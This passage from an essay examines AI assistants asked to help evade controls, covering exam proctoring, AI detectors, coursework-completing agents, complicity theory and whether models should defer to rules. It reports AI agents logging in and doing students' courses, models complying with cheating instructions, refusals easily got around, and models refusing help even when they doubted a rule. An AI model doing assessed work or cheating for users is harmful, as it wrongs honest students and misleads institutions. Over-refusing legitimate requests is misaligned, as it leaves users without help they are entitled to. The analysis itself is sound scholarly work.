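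5. It is wrong to help someone do this knowingly, unless there is a strong enough reason to excuse it.

Suppose a nursing course examines students on the menus of a records program that hospitals stopped using years ago. The first premise is close to false here, since a high mark is almost no evidence of nursing ability. But if the course uses the marks to hand out hospital placements, a student who cheats still takes a placement from someone who spent a weekend memorising the menus. The exam's design is a good reason to demand a new exam for everyone, but it doesn't justify secretly improving one student's result.

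The argument weakens further if half the class has already seen the exam paper, because the third premise fails for that half. An honest student may then reasonably feel foolish. But each additional student who cheats makes things worse for those who are still honest, and the risk to patients is no lower because cheating was common. The argument fails altogether when nobody relies on the result. Someone who takes a free web-design course for fun, with no certificate, can have an assistant do every exercise without wronging anyone.

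Some exam rules also forbid things that give no advantage on the exam. A diabetic candidate who needs to check her blood sugar on her phone isn't cheating the other candidates, though she should arrange it beforehand if she can.

### How proctoring software flags people

Automated proctoring looks for unusual behaviour and can't observe cheating directly. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, by Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, describes one widely used system. Proctorio records sound, video and keystrokes, and gives each candidate a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The score depends on weighted measures such as head and eye movement, noise, and leaving the room. The software also counts "abnormalities", differences between a candidate's behaviour and the group's average. By default, a score of 60 or more counts as high. Teachers can change which behaviours count and how heavily,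 even after the exam.

A person is supposed to check the proctoring software's results. The *F.A.Q* of HU, a Dutch institution, says that reviewers check only the moments the software picked out, and only after the exam. *Online Proctoring*, from AUAS, another Dutch institution, explains that a reviewer who suspects fraud reports it to an examination board, which investigates and decides. But not every institution checks this carefully. In 2021, the American company ProctorU stopped selling proctoring that relied on software alone, partly because its customers were reviewing only about 11% of flagged sessions.

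In 2020, Bergmans and colleagues tested Proctorio at the University of Twente by paying 30 computer science students to sit a mock exam. They told six to cheat using technical methods of their choice, five to act nervous, and the other 19 to take the test normally. The software flagged none of the 30 students. Staff who reviewed the recordings caught one of the six cheaters, and a reviewer wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students. The researchers then tried to find settings that would expose each cheater individually, but no combination worked for three of the six.

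They compare proctoring to a placebo, but six cheaters are too few to show that it never detects anything. A system that caught a third of cheaters would still miss all six about 9% of the time. The result for honest students doesn't show that false flags are rare, either. A system that wrongly flagged 5% of honest students would flag none of the 24 about 29% of the time. The volunteers also knew far more about computers than most students do. Proctorio made a similar objection when Motherboard asked about the study, and pointed to three other studies with larger samples and a wider range of students.

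Proctoring may still deter cheating. Bergmans and colleagues cite a study of two online courses in which average scores fell by 10 to 20% after the university introduced proctoring, presumably because fewer students cheated. Another study found a gap of only 3% and suggested that anxiety might explain it. If both effects are real, proctoring deters some cheating but also lowers the scores of honest students who are nervous.

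In practice, false flags are a bigger problem than the Twente test suggests. When California held its bar exam online in October 2020, proctoring software flagged more than 3,000 candidates, over a third of those who sat it, and the state bar cleared most of them on review. Deborah Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022) found that automated proctoring at an American university flagged students with darker skin more often, and women with the darkest skin most often. Constantin (2026) notes in *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets* that the European Union's AI Act classes exam-monitoring software as high-risk. This classification will require human oversight and adequate accuracy, but an amendment has postponed those requirements until December 2027.

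These errors weaken the case for using proctoring software, especially as the only evidence against someone. The rule against cheating still holds, because other candidates are entitled to fair treatment however well the software works.

### The bedroom scan

Many proctored exams begin with a room scan, in which the candidate pans a webcam around the room to show that it contains no notes or helpers. The best-known American ruling on room scans is *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), from the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio. In January 2021, Aaron Ogletree, a chemistry student, objected to a room-scan policy in his syllabus, and his professor removed it three days later. On the morning of a test in February, the university's testing office told him that a proctor would check his surroundings after all. He replied that he had confidential tax documents lying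 out and no time to secure them, but he did the scan when the proctor asked. The scan took less than a minute, and the university's contractor kept the recording.

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government, applies to Cleveland State because it is a public university. The court held that the scan was a search and weighed four factors. The privacy of a home counted heavily for Ogletree. The intrusion was brief, but it came at short notice, under a policy that staff applied inconsistently, and other students could see the scans. The university's interest in honest exams counted in its favour. The last factor was whether scans work. The university offered little evidence beyond a possible deterrent effect, and students could still have kept notes in another room. The court ruled for Ogletree but limited the remedy to him.

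The university appealed and meanwhile told students they had to accept a scan to take remotely proctored exams, according to Privacy International's *Ohio teen wins lawsuit over bedroom surveillance in remote exams*. On 4 December 2023, the federal appeals court vacated the judgment and told the lower court to dismiss the complaint, according to the proctoring company Honorlock's *Room Scans FAQs*. The appeals court acted for procedural reasons, so it's still unclear whether public universities may demand these scans. Benne's *The Constitution and Online Exams* adds that the lower court never examined whether Ogletree had consented, and argues that future courts should consider teachers' power over students and whether the student knew he could refuse.

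An assistant can't tell a student that room scans are unconstitutional, because no ruling now establishes that. It can help her ask for a room on campus or object before the exam, as Ogletree did when he challenged the scan policy in his syllabus. Helping her fake the scan would be different, because a method that hides an honest student's tax forms would also hide a cheater's notes.

### Disguising AI-written work

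Students also ask assistants to make AI-written essays look human so that a detector won't catch them. An AI detector uses patterns in the wording to estimate how likely a model is to have written a text. It has no record of how the student worked, so an honest student who is flagged can't easily prove it wrong.

Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven AI detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they were nearly always right about essays by American eighth-graders. Some newer products do much better. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas (2025) found that the best commercial detector they tested wrongly flagged almost no medium-length or longer passages, although an open-source detector made many mistakes.

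Even a small error rate matters at the scale of a university. When Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023, it noted that it had submitted 75,000 papers in 2022. At the 1% error rate Turnitin claimed, the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, and dismissed roughly a quarter of all referrals after investigation. It stopped using its detector in March 2025. By October 2026, the trend was wide enough to make a news agency headline, Digital Journal's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026).

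An assistant should decline to disguise an essay that a model wrote if the course requires the student's own work, because the disguise exists only to deceive the marker. A student who wrote her own essay and fears a false accusation has a legitimate worry, but advising her to rewrite it with AI to lower the detector's score would be a mistake. It would put AI-written sentences into an essay that had none, and might make the accusation true. The assistant can suggest that she keep her drafts and version history. If she is accused, it can help her explain the detectors' error rates and prepare to discuss the essay with her tutor. The assistant can also help someone polish a blog post in any style, because that doesn't evade any institution's control.

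### Agents that take the course

AI agents can now complete entire courses as well as write essays. California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) describes agents that log in to Canvas, a widely used course platform, with a student's password and complete quizzes, discussions and assignments. Roytburg's *Perplexity’s 31-year-old CEO horrified after seeing a student* (2025) describes a 16-second video in which Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, raced through what appeared to be a 45-minute assignment on the teaching site Coursera. By August 2026, some American students were playing games while agents took their entire online courses, according to a New York Times report relayed in Sina's *智能体成“逃课神器* (2026).

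Perplexity's chief executive replied to the video with "Absolutely don't do this." But according to The Verge's *Tech companies don’t care that students use their AI agents to cheat*, the company had already run an advertisement in which an actor told students that the browser could take quizzes for them. A spokesperson said that "cheaters in school ultimately only cheat themselves", which ignores the other people the fairness argument is about. OpenAI had added a study mode to ChatGPT that doesn't give answers, but its agent could write an essay and submit it on Canvas. Educators found that agents refused academic work inconsistently, and one lecturer easily got past the refusals.

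Einstein, an AI agent launched in February 2026, was built solely to do students' coursework. Its makers promised that it would log in to Canvas, watch lectures and submit assignments while the student slept. They took it down within days, apparently because of a trademark complaint from the owners of Albert Einstein's name rather than the outcry over cheating, according to Times Higher Education's *Strange case of ‘Einstein AI’ spotlights chatbot concerns* (2026). In 404 Media's *What’s the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?*, its co-creator, Advait Paliwal, said that such tools free people from academic labour as cars freed horses from pulling carriages. Anna Mills, a lecturer in California, replied that many people who work full time or raise families can only earn a degree online, and that employers will stop trusting those degrees if agents can earn them.

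Course platforms say they can't solve this alone. Instructure, which makes Canvas, told The Verge that it would never be able to block agents completely. Blackboard's *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) explains that an agent uses the student's account, so its clicks look like the student's. Blackboard wants developers to attach a cryptographic signature to everything an agent does online so that platforms can recognise it. This would help with agents from large companies, but a student could still choose one that doesn't sign its actions. Platforms have more control during an exam. When Google tested a "Homework Help" button in its Chrome browser, the proctoring software at the University of Missouri System (2025) made students close it before they could continue an exam. Google later paused its test of the button.

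Universities can also change what they assess. An MIT committee concluded in August 2026 that AI could complete almost all of the university's written undergraduate assignments (Spitalniak, 2026, *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says*). An essay written at home therefore now shows much less about a student. But California Virtual Campus warns that a return to handwritten or in-person exams would be hardest on working adults and disabled students. Every student who uses an agent to pass makes that return more likely, and so may harm students on other courses.

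An agent usually has better evidence than a chatbot about what it is doing. A chatbot may see only a pasted question, whereas an agent that opens a quiz can read on the page that it is graded. Unless the instructor has allowed agents, it should stop and offer to help the student learn the material. If it continued, it would also be submitting the work itself, which affects how much responsibility it shares for the result.

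### Could laws against cheating services apply?

England and Australia both outlawed the sale of academic cheating services before ChatGPT existed. The laws targeted essay mills, companies that write students' coursework for a fee, and neither law punishes the student.

England's Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022 makes it an offence to complete all or part of an assignment commercially for a student who must do it personally. This includes supplying material for the student to use in the assignment. The penalty is a fine, but suppliers have a defence if they could not with reasonable diligence have known what the work was for. A 2020 Australian law covers higher education and forbids providing work that is, or could reasonably be regarded as, a substantial part of a task that students must undertake personally. Commercial suppliers face up to two years in prison, and unpaid suppliers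 can face a civil penalty.

A company is a legal person under both laws, so a business that sold something like Einstein to students in either country would be taking a serious risk. It couldn't plausibly claim not to know what the work was for. It is less clear how the laws apply to a general assistant, because most essays it writes aren't for assessment and its developer never sees most of the requests. But if a student writes that the essay is due on Friday and has to be her own work, a court would have to decide whether the company counts as knowing what she told the model. A prosecutor could also argue that reasonable diligence includes training the model to recognise such requests. On a natural reading, these laws could apply to a general assistant in such a case, but a developer that trains its model to decline obvious requests has a good defence.

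### Case B: the flagged student

The first student in Case B wants to defeat the proctoring software so that she can cheat, and the assistant should refuse. Neither the software's poor record nor a badly written exam would justify cheating. The assistant can tell her in general terms what such software records, since candidates are entitled to know that, and it can help her revise. If she is ill or too far behind to catch up, it can help her ask for a later date.

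In the variant, the student has a disability that causes movements the software wrongly flags. The assistant should help her as fully as it can, and she can get almost everything she needs without evading the monitoring. The software compares her with the group's average, so it is likely to flag her even if she doesn't cheat. Her teacher can set Proctorio to ignore head and eye movement, and Honorlock lets institutions make exceptions for individual students. Tonight, the assistant can draft a message to the teacher and the disability office that names the setting and asks them to change it before Thursday or offer a human invigilator. In many countries, the law requires such reasonable adjustments.

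If nobody answers in time, she can tell the proctor about the movements at the start, so the recording includes her explanation. If the software flags her anyway, the assistant can help her request the recording and the settings, match each flag to a symptom her doctor can confirm, and put her case to the examination board. The assistant doesn't have to verify her account, because the university will ask for medical evidence before it changes anything.

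It should still decline to help her feed the software a false picture of herself sitting still. A cheat could use the same trick, and if a reviewer discovered it, she would find it much harder to explain than her movements. The refusal does leave her worse off than the other candidates. She has to disclose a medical condition and perhaps wait weeks for her result because of a fault in software she didn't choose.

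## How far an assistant answers for what users do with its help

The disabled student in Case B goes without one kind of help because someone who is cheating could use it too. That reasoning assumes an assistant is partly responsible for what people do with its answers. Philosophers call this complicity, which means moral responsibility for contributing to someone else's wrongdoing.

### What makes a helper complicit

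Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* that a helper is complicit if she contributes voluntarily and knows, or should have known, that she is contributing and that the other person's act is wrong. On this view, a shopkeeper who sells a ladder to a man who has just described the burglary he is planning is complicit even if she only wants the money. The philosopher Christopher Kutz also requires that the helper intend to take part. By that standard an assistant would rarely be complicit, since it answers thousands of strangers without joining in anything they do. Lepora and Goodin reply that people often contribute to things without joining them, as when someone gives money to a Boy Scout troop.

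Crossing the threshold means only that the helper has a case to answer. Helping may still be right overall, and Lepora and Goodin apply their account to aid organisations in Rwandan refugee camps that perpetrators of the genocide controlled. How much blame a helper deserves, before anyone considers what good the help did, depends on four things:

- how bad the wrong is;
- how responsible the helper is, which depends on choice and knowledge;
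- how much the help contributes;
- how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

A web summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, expresses a helper's blame as an equation: blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose). A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has no responsibility, so both terms are zero. A helper who doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose can still be to blame, because the first term doesn't depend on shared purpose.

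An assistant that helps a user evade a restriction is complicit only if the evasion is wrong. Helping the journalist in Case D get past the firewall contributes to no wrong, however much she depends on that help. Tests that treat every illegal act as wrong don't account for this. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) scores replies to illicit requests partly on "responsibility", with one point for warning about the consequences and one for advice such as "Please follow the law". That standard is reasonable for fraud, but it would give full marks to a reply that warned the journalist and told her to follow the law without helping her.

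An assistant's responsibility for helping with an act depends on how bad the act is, not on how much the person who commits it is to blame. Suppose a man has coached a ten-year-old to ask an assistant for a way to message him in secret. The child isn't to blame, but an assistant that helped would be contributing to something terrible.

Lepora and Goodin measure much of the contribution by what they call centrality. They list the ways the wrong might come about, weight each by its probability, and calculate what share of the total depends on the helper. If a candidate has ten equally likely ways to cheat and four of them need the assistant, its centrality is 0.4. A contribution also counts for less when many choices and accidents still lie between the help and the wrong, and for more when nobody can undo it. All of these judgments depend on what the helper could have expected at the time.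 An assistant isn't to blame for believing a user who turns out to have lied if it had good reason to believe him, but it is still to blame for reckless help that happened to hurt nobody.

It is unclear whether a language model can know or choose anything in the sense these conditions require. Its developer can, so the conditions make most sense as a standard for how developers train their models. The user is also responsible. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that participants punished people for selfish behaviour about equally whether those people had followed advice from a human or an AI. Participants held the AI adviser less responsible than the human one, although that result was exploratory.

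### Anthropic's factors and the two locksmiths

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic still calls it the final authority on that. It lists eight considerations that affect how much weight a possible harm should get, most of which have a counterpart in the philosophers' account.

| Factor in the constitution | Nearest idea in Lepora and Goodin | Example |
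|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | Centrality, knowledge | Few people who ask what a VPN is intend any harm |
| Difference the help makes | Centrality | The user could find the same answer in a minute |
| Severity and reversibility | Badness of the wrong | A lost afternoon of work, or a former partner's death |
| Number of people affected | Badness of the wrong | One bored employee, or every customer of a bank |
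| Direct or indirect cause | Proximity | Sitting an exam, or explaining how proctoring works |
| Consent | None | A journalist accepts a risk of arrest, but her sources haven't |
| Degree of responsibility | Choice and knowledge | The user invented an abusive father |
| Vulnerability | None | The user may be a child |

Anthropic's list omits shared purpose. This matters little in practice, because a model has no obvious stake in a user's fraud and the knowledge conditions already cover a user who announces a plan to commit it. A more important difference is that the constitution has the model weigh harms, while complicity requires a wrong. An employer that can no longer read union messages has arguably been harmed, but nobody has wronged it. To set that harm aside, the model has to draw on other values that the constitution lists without ranking, such as freedom from undue surveillance.

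The constitution also holds that causing harm directly is generally worse than making it possible for someone else. In its example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. The comparison is convincing because each pupil decides for himself how to use the lesson, and most never burgle anyone. It is less convincing if a pupil asks about the lock on his ex-wife's door and the teacher draws him a diagram. The locksmith is still only teaching, but he now knows what the lesson is for, and the burglary may depend on it. A locksmith who opens the door for a woman locked out of her own flat is much more directly involved than either teacher, but he wrongs nobody.

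### "They could find it anyway"

Much of what an assistant could tell someone about evasion is already online, but repeating it can still do harm. Askell and colleagues give availability some weight. They think it is probably fine to say which household chemicals form a dangerous gas when mixed, since this is easy to find and useful for safety. They think an assistant should be more hesitant to give step-by-step instructions for making the gas, even if those are available elsewhere.

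One weakness in the argument is that having access to information doesn't mean being able to use it. The best evidence comes from biology, where researchers worry about information that can serve both harmless and harmful ends. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult computer-based problems, some with a time limit of up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models and the internet were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four problem sets that experts had attempted.

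A larger trial in a real laboratory found a much smaller effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI for eight weeks. The main sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the group using the internet without AI, a difference that wasn't significant. The AI group got somewhat further, with a larger share reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models were from mid-2025, and today's are much stronger.

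The two results are compatible if AI helps most when the hard part of a task is finding and combining information, and least when it is manual skill. Getting around a web filter takes hardly any manual skill, so I suspect tailored help makes more difference there than the laboratory trial suggests, though neither study tested this.

People ignore even information they could easily reach. Chen and Yang gave Beijing students a circumvention tool, and nearly all of those who got no encouragement ignored the information it opened up. An assistant that only names a tool is doing something similar to handing it out, while one that answers follow-up questions and suggests what to read is closer to providing the encouragement that did change students' habits.

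A helper may still bear some responsibility even when the help makes no difference to the outcome. If four marksmen in a firing squad hit the heart at once, each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Lepora and Goodin still count each shot as a contribution, because the other three guns might have jammed. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, goes further and argues that people who knowingly take part in a collective harm are to blame whether or not they causally contribute to it. Both arguments, though, depend on the helper knowing what the help is for. A marksman knows the squad's purpose, but an assistant that answers a general question about VPNs usually has no reason to think anyone is doing wrong.

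When information is easy to find elsewhere, an assistant's help does less good as well as less harm. If a cheat could find a method in five minutes, an honest student could too, so a refusal would delay her by only five minutes. Availability therefore favours helping only when people with bad intentions are better at finding the information than people with good ones. They sometimes are, since a controlling husband may have all evening to search while his wife has ten minutes on a borrowed phone. In Russia, where the regulator can block pages that explain evasion, readers may not be able to find the information elsewhere at all.

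### Why one answer works as a policy

An assistant usually has only the text of a request, whereas a neighbour who lends someone a phone can see who is asking and perhaps knows the family. Many other people also send the assistant the same text for different reasons. Askell and colleagues therefore suggest imagining 1,000 users who send a given message and choosing the best single response to all of them. They think some tasks are so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the help. They consider other tasks acceptable even if most senders mean harm, because the senders could do little harm with the help.

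A user's story is evidence about who is likely to be writing, but other people can copy it. If "my father hits me" reliably produced instructions for disabling a monitoring app, more people would learn to type it, and a smaller proportion of them would be honest. An assistant can still safely act on a story when the help it unlocks, such as a helpline number, would be harmless even if the story were false.

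Askell and colleagues say that someone who lies to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for what follows. This is plausible for a single conversation, but it excuses a developer less, because the developer knows that some users' stories are false even though it can't tell which. If it expects 300 of every 1,000 users to lie, it can't claim that it didn't foresee those lies.

The drawback of treating answers as policies is that honest users get less help because of what other users would do with it. The constitution recommends declining without judgement and acknowledging that the user probably means no harm. This is polite, but she still has her original problem. Sometimes the assistant can do better by asking why she needs the information, because something safer may serve her just as well.

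### A worked example

All the values in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people send an assistant the same message, and 700 of them have a good reason. The values for the other 300 include the effects of their actions on third parties.

| Response | Each of the 700 | Each of the 300 | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full help | +1 | −4 | −500 | −0.5 |
| General information | +0.6 | −0.5 | +270 | +0.27 |
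| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving general information has the highest average value, even though most senders are honest and would be better served by full help. If p is the share of honest senders, the average value of full help is p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4. Refusal has a value of zero, so full help beats it only if more than 80% of senders have a good reason.

At 81%, general information is still a better choice than full help. It is worth 0.6p − 0.5(1 − p), or 1.1p − 0.5, so it is better than refusal once p exceeds about 45%, and full help is better only above about 90%. Between 80% and 90%, a developer that considered only full help and refusal would choose full help, leaving its users and the people around them worse off than a general answer would.

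Refusal may also harm honest users by leaving them in trouble. If that harm is scored as −1 each, refusal averages −0.7 when 70% of users are honest, which is worse than full help at −0.5. The break-even point between the two falls from 80% to 67%, or to 50% if the harm is scored as −3. General information is still the best option if it is worth +0.6 to each honest user. But someone who has to reach a women's shelter tonight gains almost nothing from an outline of how monitoring apps work. If general information leaves each honest user below −0.5, full help is the best of the three even at 70%.

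The same calculation can account for help that is available elsewhere. If refusing is again harmless and half of all senders would have got the same help from another source, full help is worth +0.5 for an honest sender and −2 for a dishonest one, and the break-even point stays at 80%. If half of the dishonest senders but none of the honest ones would have found it, the values are +1 and −2, and the break-even point drops to 67%.

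If full help gives each honest user a benefit b and lets each dishonest user do harm h, it is better than a harmless refusal when the share of honest users exceeds h/(b + h). With b set at 1, h might be 0.1 for help with reading a blocked newspaper, so full help would be better even if only one user in ten were honest. For help with removing a court-ordered tag, h might be 1,000, and even 99.9% honest users would be slightly too few.

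Averages can mislead when the harm is severe, because they let many small benefits to users outweigh a death. The former partner in Case D's variant never agreed to that trade, and no number of users spared an inconvenient curfew would make it acceptable. Developers also don't know what share of senders are honest. They can estimate it for common requests, but if they guessed 70% when the true share was 95%, they would withhold full help when they should give it.

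### Explaining, planning, building and acting

General information and full help are two of several levels of help an assistant can give. For the employee in Case A who wants to bill a client for hours she spends asleep, an assistant could explain what activity trackers record, plan how she could fake activity on the one at her office, write a program to fake it, or operate her computer while she sleeps.

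The explanation contributes least directly to the fraud. She would still have to find a method, decide to use it and send the bill, and an honest colleague might want the same explanation. A plan that fits her office and her purpose has fewer innocent uses. Lepora and Goodin distinguish people who make a plan from those who only carry out their part of someone else's. A scientist who helps devise the plan for a nuclear bomb and one who does a technical job on it for pay are both complicit, but their roles differ greatly. An assistant that works out how she could avoid getting caught helps make the plan.

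A program may require less planning from the assistant if she has specified exactly what it should do. But people who couldn't have written the program can use it, she can share it with the whole office, and the assistant can't take it back. Whether it contributes more than the plan depends on the details. A few lines of code she could have written herself probably matter less than advice about a weakness in the tracker that she would never have noticed.

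If the assistant operates the computer, its actions are part of the deception. People in that position, whom Lepora and Goodin call co-principals, do the wrong themselves, which is normally worse than contributing to it. The assistant is then like the locksmith in the constitution's comparison who breaks into a house.

Acting for users also makes it easier for them to be dishonest, as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found. Participants reported die rolls and were paid more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, about 75% when they had to tell a machine exactly what to report for each roll, and about 15% when they only had to set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit. Only a few cents were at stake, so the percentages may not carry over to a job or a degree. But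 "keep my status active until five" is the same kind of instruction as the dial setting, because the user never has to tell anyone to lie.

A human helper may also refuse. In another experiment, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a person or an AI model to follow. About half of the people who received instructions to cheat fully refused, although they would have earned more by complying, while the models overwhelmingly complied. Those models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The participants didn't ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from people, so the vagueness of the dial seems to have tempted them more than delegating to a machine did.

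Gabriel and colleagues similarly warn that more autonomous assistants allow more serious misuse. An agent should therefore need better evidence than a chatbot does before it helps with evasion. It can often find that evidence on the screen, as with the graded quiz, and it can also stop between steps to ask. If a user tells it to keep her status active, it can say that this would mean faking activity and ask what she is working on.

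When an assistant gives less than the user asked for, it should say so. Askell and colleagues want Claude to say when it is declining all or part of a task, even if it doesn't explain why, and not to pass off a deliberately weaker answer as its best. The woman seeking shelter, who has ten minutes on a borrowed phone, needs to know right away that she should try someone else.

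## Should an assistant judge the rule or defer to it?

The argument for helping the journalist in Case D depends on her having no obligation to obey the firewall. Someone has to decide whether she has one, and that could be the assistant, a court, the company that trained the model, or the journalist herself. People can agree that the firewall is unjust and still disagree about who should decide.

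### The argument for helping

The argument has the same form for any rule:

1. The rule is defeated.
2. The user has no duty to obey a defeated rule.
3. Evading the rule would wrong nobody, so the user may do it.
4. Helping someone do what she may do is permissible.
5. An assistant should give help that is useful and permissible.

It follows that the assistant should help.

Premise 2 is true by definition. Premises 1 and 3 depend on the case, and one can hold without the other. The permit rule may be defeated for the food vendor whom inspectors singled out, but evading it could still make her customers ill. Premise 4 has exceptions for people in special roles. For example, a litigant may write the most persuasive brief she can, but the judge in her case is not allowed to help her write it.

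| Position | Where it departs from the argument | Who decides about the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Rejects premise 4 for illegal acts, or stops the assistant acting on its own view of premise 1 | Legislatures and courts, or the developer's published rules |
| Judgment | Accepts every premise | The assistant |
| Loyalty | Reaches the conclusion without premise 1 | The user |
| Balance | Rejects premise 5, because useful and permissible help can still cost others too much | Whoever weighs the claims of user, developer and society |

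### Deference to law and published rules

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents serve their users loyally but refuse to do anything illegal for them. An agent that followed this strictly wouldn't help a user bypass a firewall in a country where that is illegal, even if the user did nothing morally wrong by bypassing it.

People who think an assistant should defer to the law argue mainly from legitimacy. If a developer trains a model on its own ethical views, a small group of employees sets limits for everyone who uses it. In a republic, a law needs the approval of representatives chosen by different electorates, and courts can strike it down if it violates basic rights. People also agree on where to find the law, and courts can settle disputes about what it means, while ethics has no such procedure.

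O'Keefe and colleagues don't ask AI agents to obey every law. They care far more that agents obey laws against murder than laws against jaywalking, and they accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. They are most confident about agents that do government work, which is very different from answering a pupil's question about a web filter.

Many controls, such as a company's tracker policy or a father's monitoring app, aren't laws, and evading them is often not a crime. An assistant limited only by the law would have little reason to refuse the 15-year-old in Case C, whatever the parent had found on the phone. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes compliance with the law as a lower bound that complements other safeguards. Its co-authors include O'Keefe, Lazar and Gabriel, so prominent advocates of deference, judgment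 and balance agree on at least that point.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a broader case for deference. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI instead wants models to follow a published ranking of instructions, even when some people dislike the result. An assistant rarely knows a user's full situation, and the public can debate a written rule more easily than a judgment made in a private conversation.

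But refusing to help can take a moral side too. Suppose a housing association bans vegetables in front gardens, and a resident asks how to disguise her tomatoes. A model that refuses just because there is a rule has put the association above the user, although the association has no place in the ranking of instructions. By contrast, OpenAI wants models to help write a business plan for a tobacco company without first asking the user to justify it ethically, and the resident's request hardly needs more justification than that. The argument therefore supports neutrality about users' aims, within limits set by law and safety, better than it supports siding with whoever made a rule.

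OpenAI could reply that any limit favours one side, and that it is better to do this in a published rule that critics can attack. That is a good reason to publish the rules, but not to make them favour housing associations. The company also concedes that explicit rules won't cover everything, and that more autonomous systems will increasingly have to reason well about human values in context.

### Judging the rule itself

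The philosopher Seth Lazar, one of Pattison's co-authors, thinks models should have "normative competence", which he defines in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. An assistant with this competence would check premises 1 and 3 for itself.

He argues that agents will face far more situations than anyone can write rules for. Existing rules need interpreting, and people can't review every decision without losing the benefit of having an agent. No rulebook would list the hiker cut off by floods, but a competent assistant would see that he should cross the farmland. Pattison and colleagues similarly want models to notice when something merely "rule-shaped" has no authority.

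Lazar asks models to make reasonable judgments, which are well argued and fall within a socially acceptable range. He doesn't expect them to find the one right answer. This standard is modest, but it gives little guidance on rules that reasonable people dispute, such as a ban on social media for under-16s. One assistant could help a teenager evade the ban while another refused, and both might meet the standard.

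The philosopher Raphaël Millière doubts that current models can do this kind of reasoning. In *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment* (2025), he argues that training models to be helpful, honest and harmless gives them "shallow behavioral dispositions" but no genuine capacity to deliberate when those norms conflict. Attackers can exploit this by setting one norm against another. People can resist similar tricks by stopping to think about the conflict, but Millière argues that models can't do so reliably, even those trained to reason before they answer. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* similarly argues that models can learn to refuse certain prompts and repeat safety phrases without being able to resolve conflicts in new cases.

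When a user asks for help evading a control, helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. If Millière is right, the assistant's answer may depend less on whether the rule is just than on how the request is worded, such as whether it contains the word "bypass".

Lazar's research group has evidence on the other side. In an early experiment with only 12 cases, judges who didn't know who had written each moral analysis rated the models' work at least as highly as people's. The models did worse relative to people when irrelevant detail was added. In a later experiment with 1,000 cases, models picked out much the same morally relevant features with or without added distractions. Models also matched philosophers at writing criteria for marking moral reasoning.

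These results make it hard to argue that models only react to surface wording. But they mostly test whether models recognise reasons, and Millière also worries about how models behave when someone is trying to manipulate them. Lazar himself distinguishes knowing what the reasons support from being disposed to act on it. The models that Pattison and colleagues tested often recognised that it was doubtful whether a rule should be obeyed, but refused to help anyway.

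Models' judgments also aren't very consistent with one another. Lazar reports a test that measured, in effect, whether a model becomes steadily more likely to choose an option as the option improves. The best models scored between 70% and 80%. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of a single stable one. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say that researchers have paid too little attention to whether models correctly apply moral norms that depend on context, which is the skill an assistant needs here. Millière's claim that models can't deliberate is probably out of date, but his worry about manipulation still stands.

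### Loyalty to the user

A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, has a legal duty to put another person's interests first. Aguirre and colleagues (2020) and Benthall and Shekman (2023) have proposed a similar duty for AI systems, which Kolt and colleagues summarise as acting strictly in users' best interests while avoiding wrongdoing.

This position doesn't depend on premise 1. A tenant doesn't have to convince her lawyer that the landlord's rule is unjust to get advice, and the landlord has his own lawyer. Employers and states already have software, staff and money, so there is a case for giving the user at least one adviser on her side.

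Loyalty also addresses a conflict of interest that the other positions tend to neglect. An employee who asks her company's chatbot about the activity tracker is getting advice from a system her employer configured. A loyal assistant would at least tell her that it was her employer's chatbot. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that agents controlled by dominant platforms will deepen surveillance and proposes agents that act for users instead, according to a summary by Lazar's group, MINT Lab.

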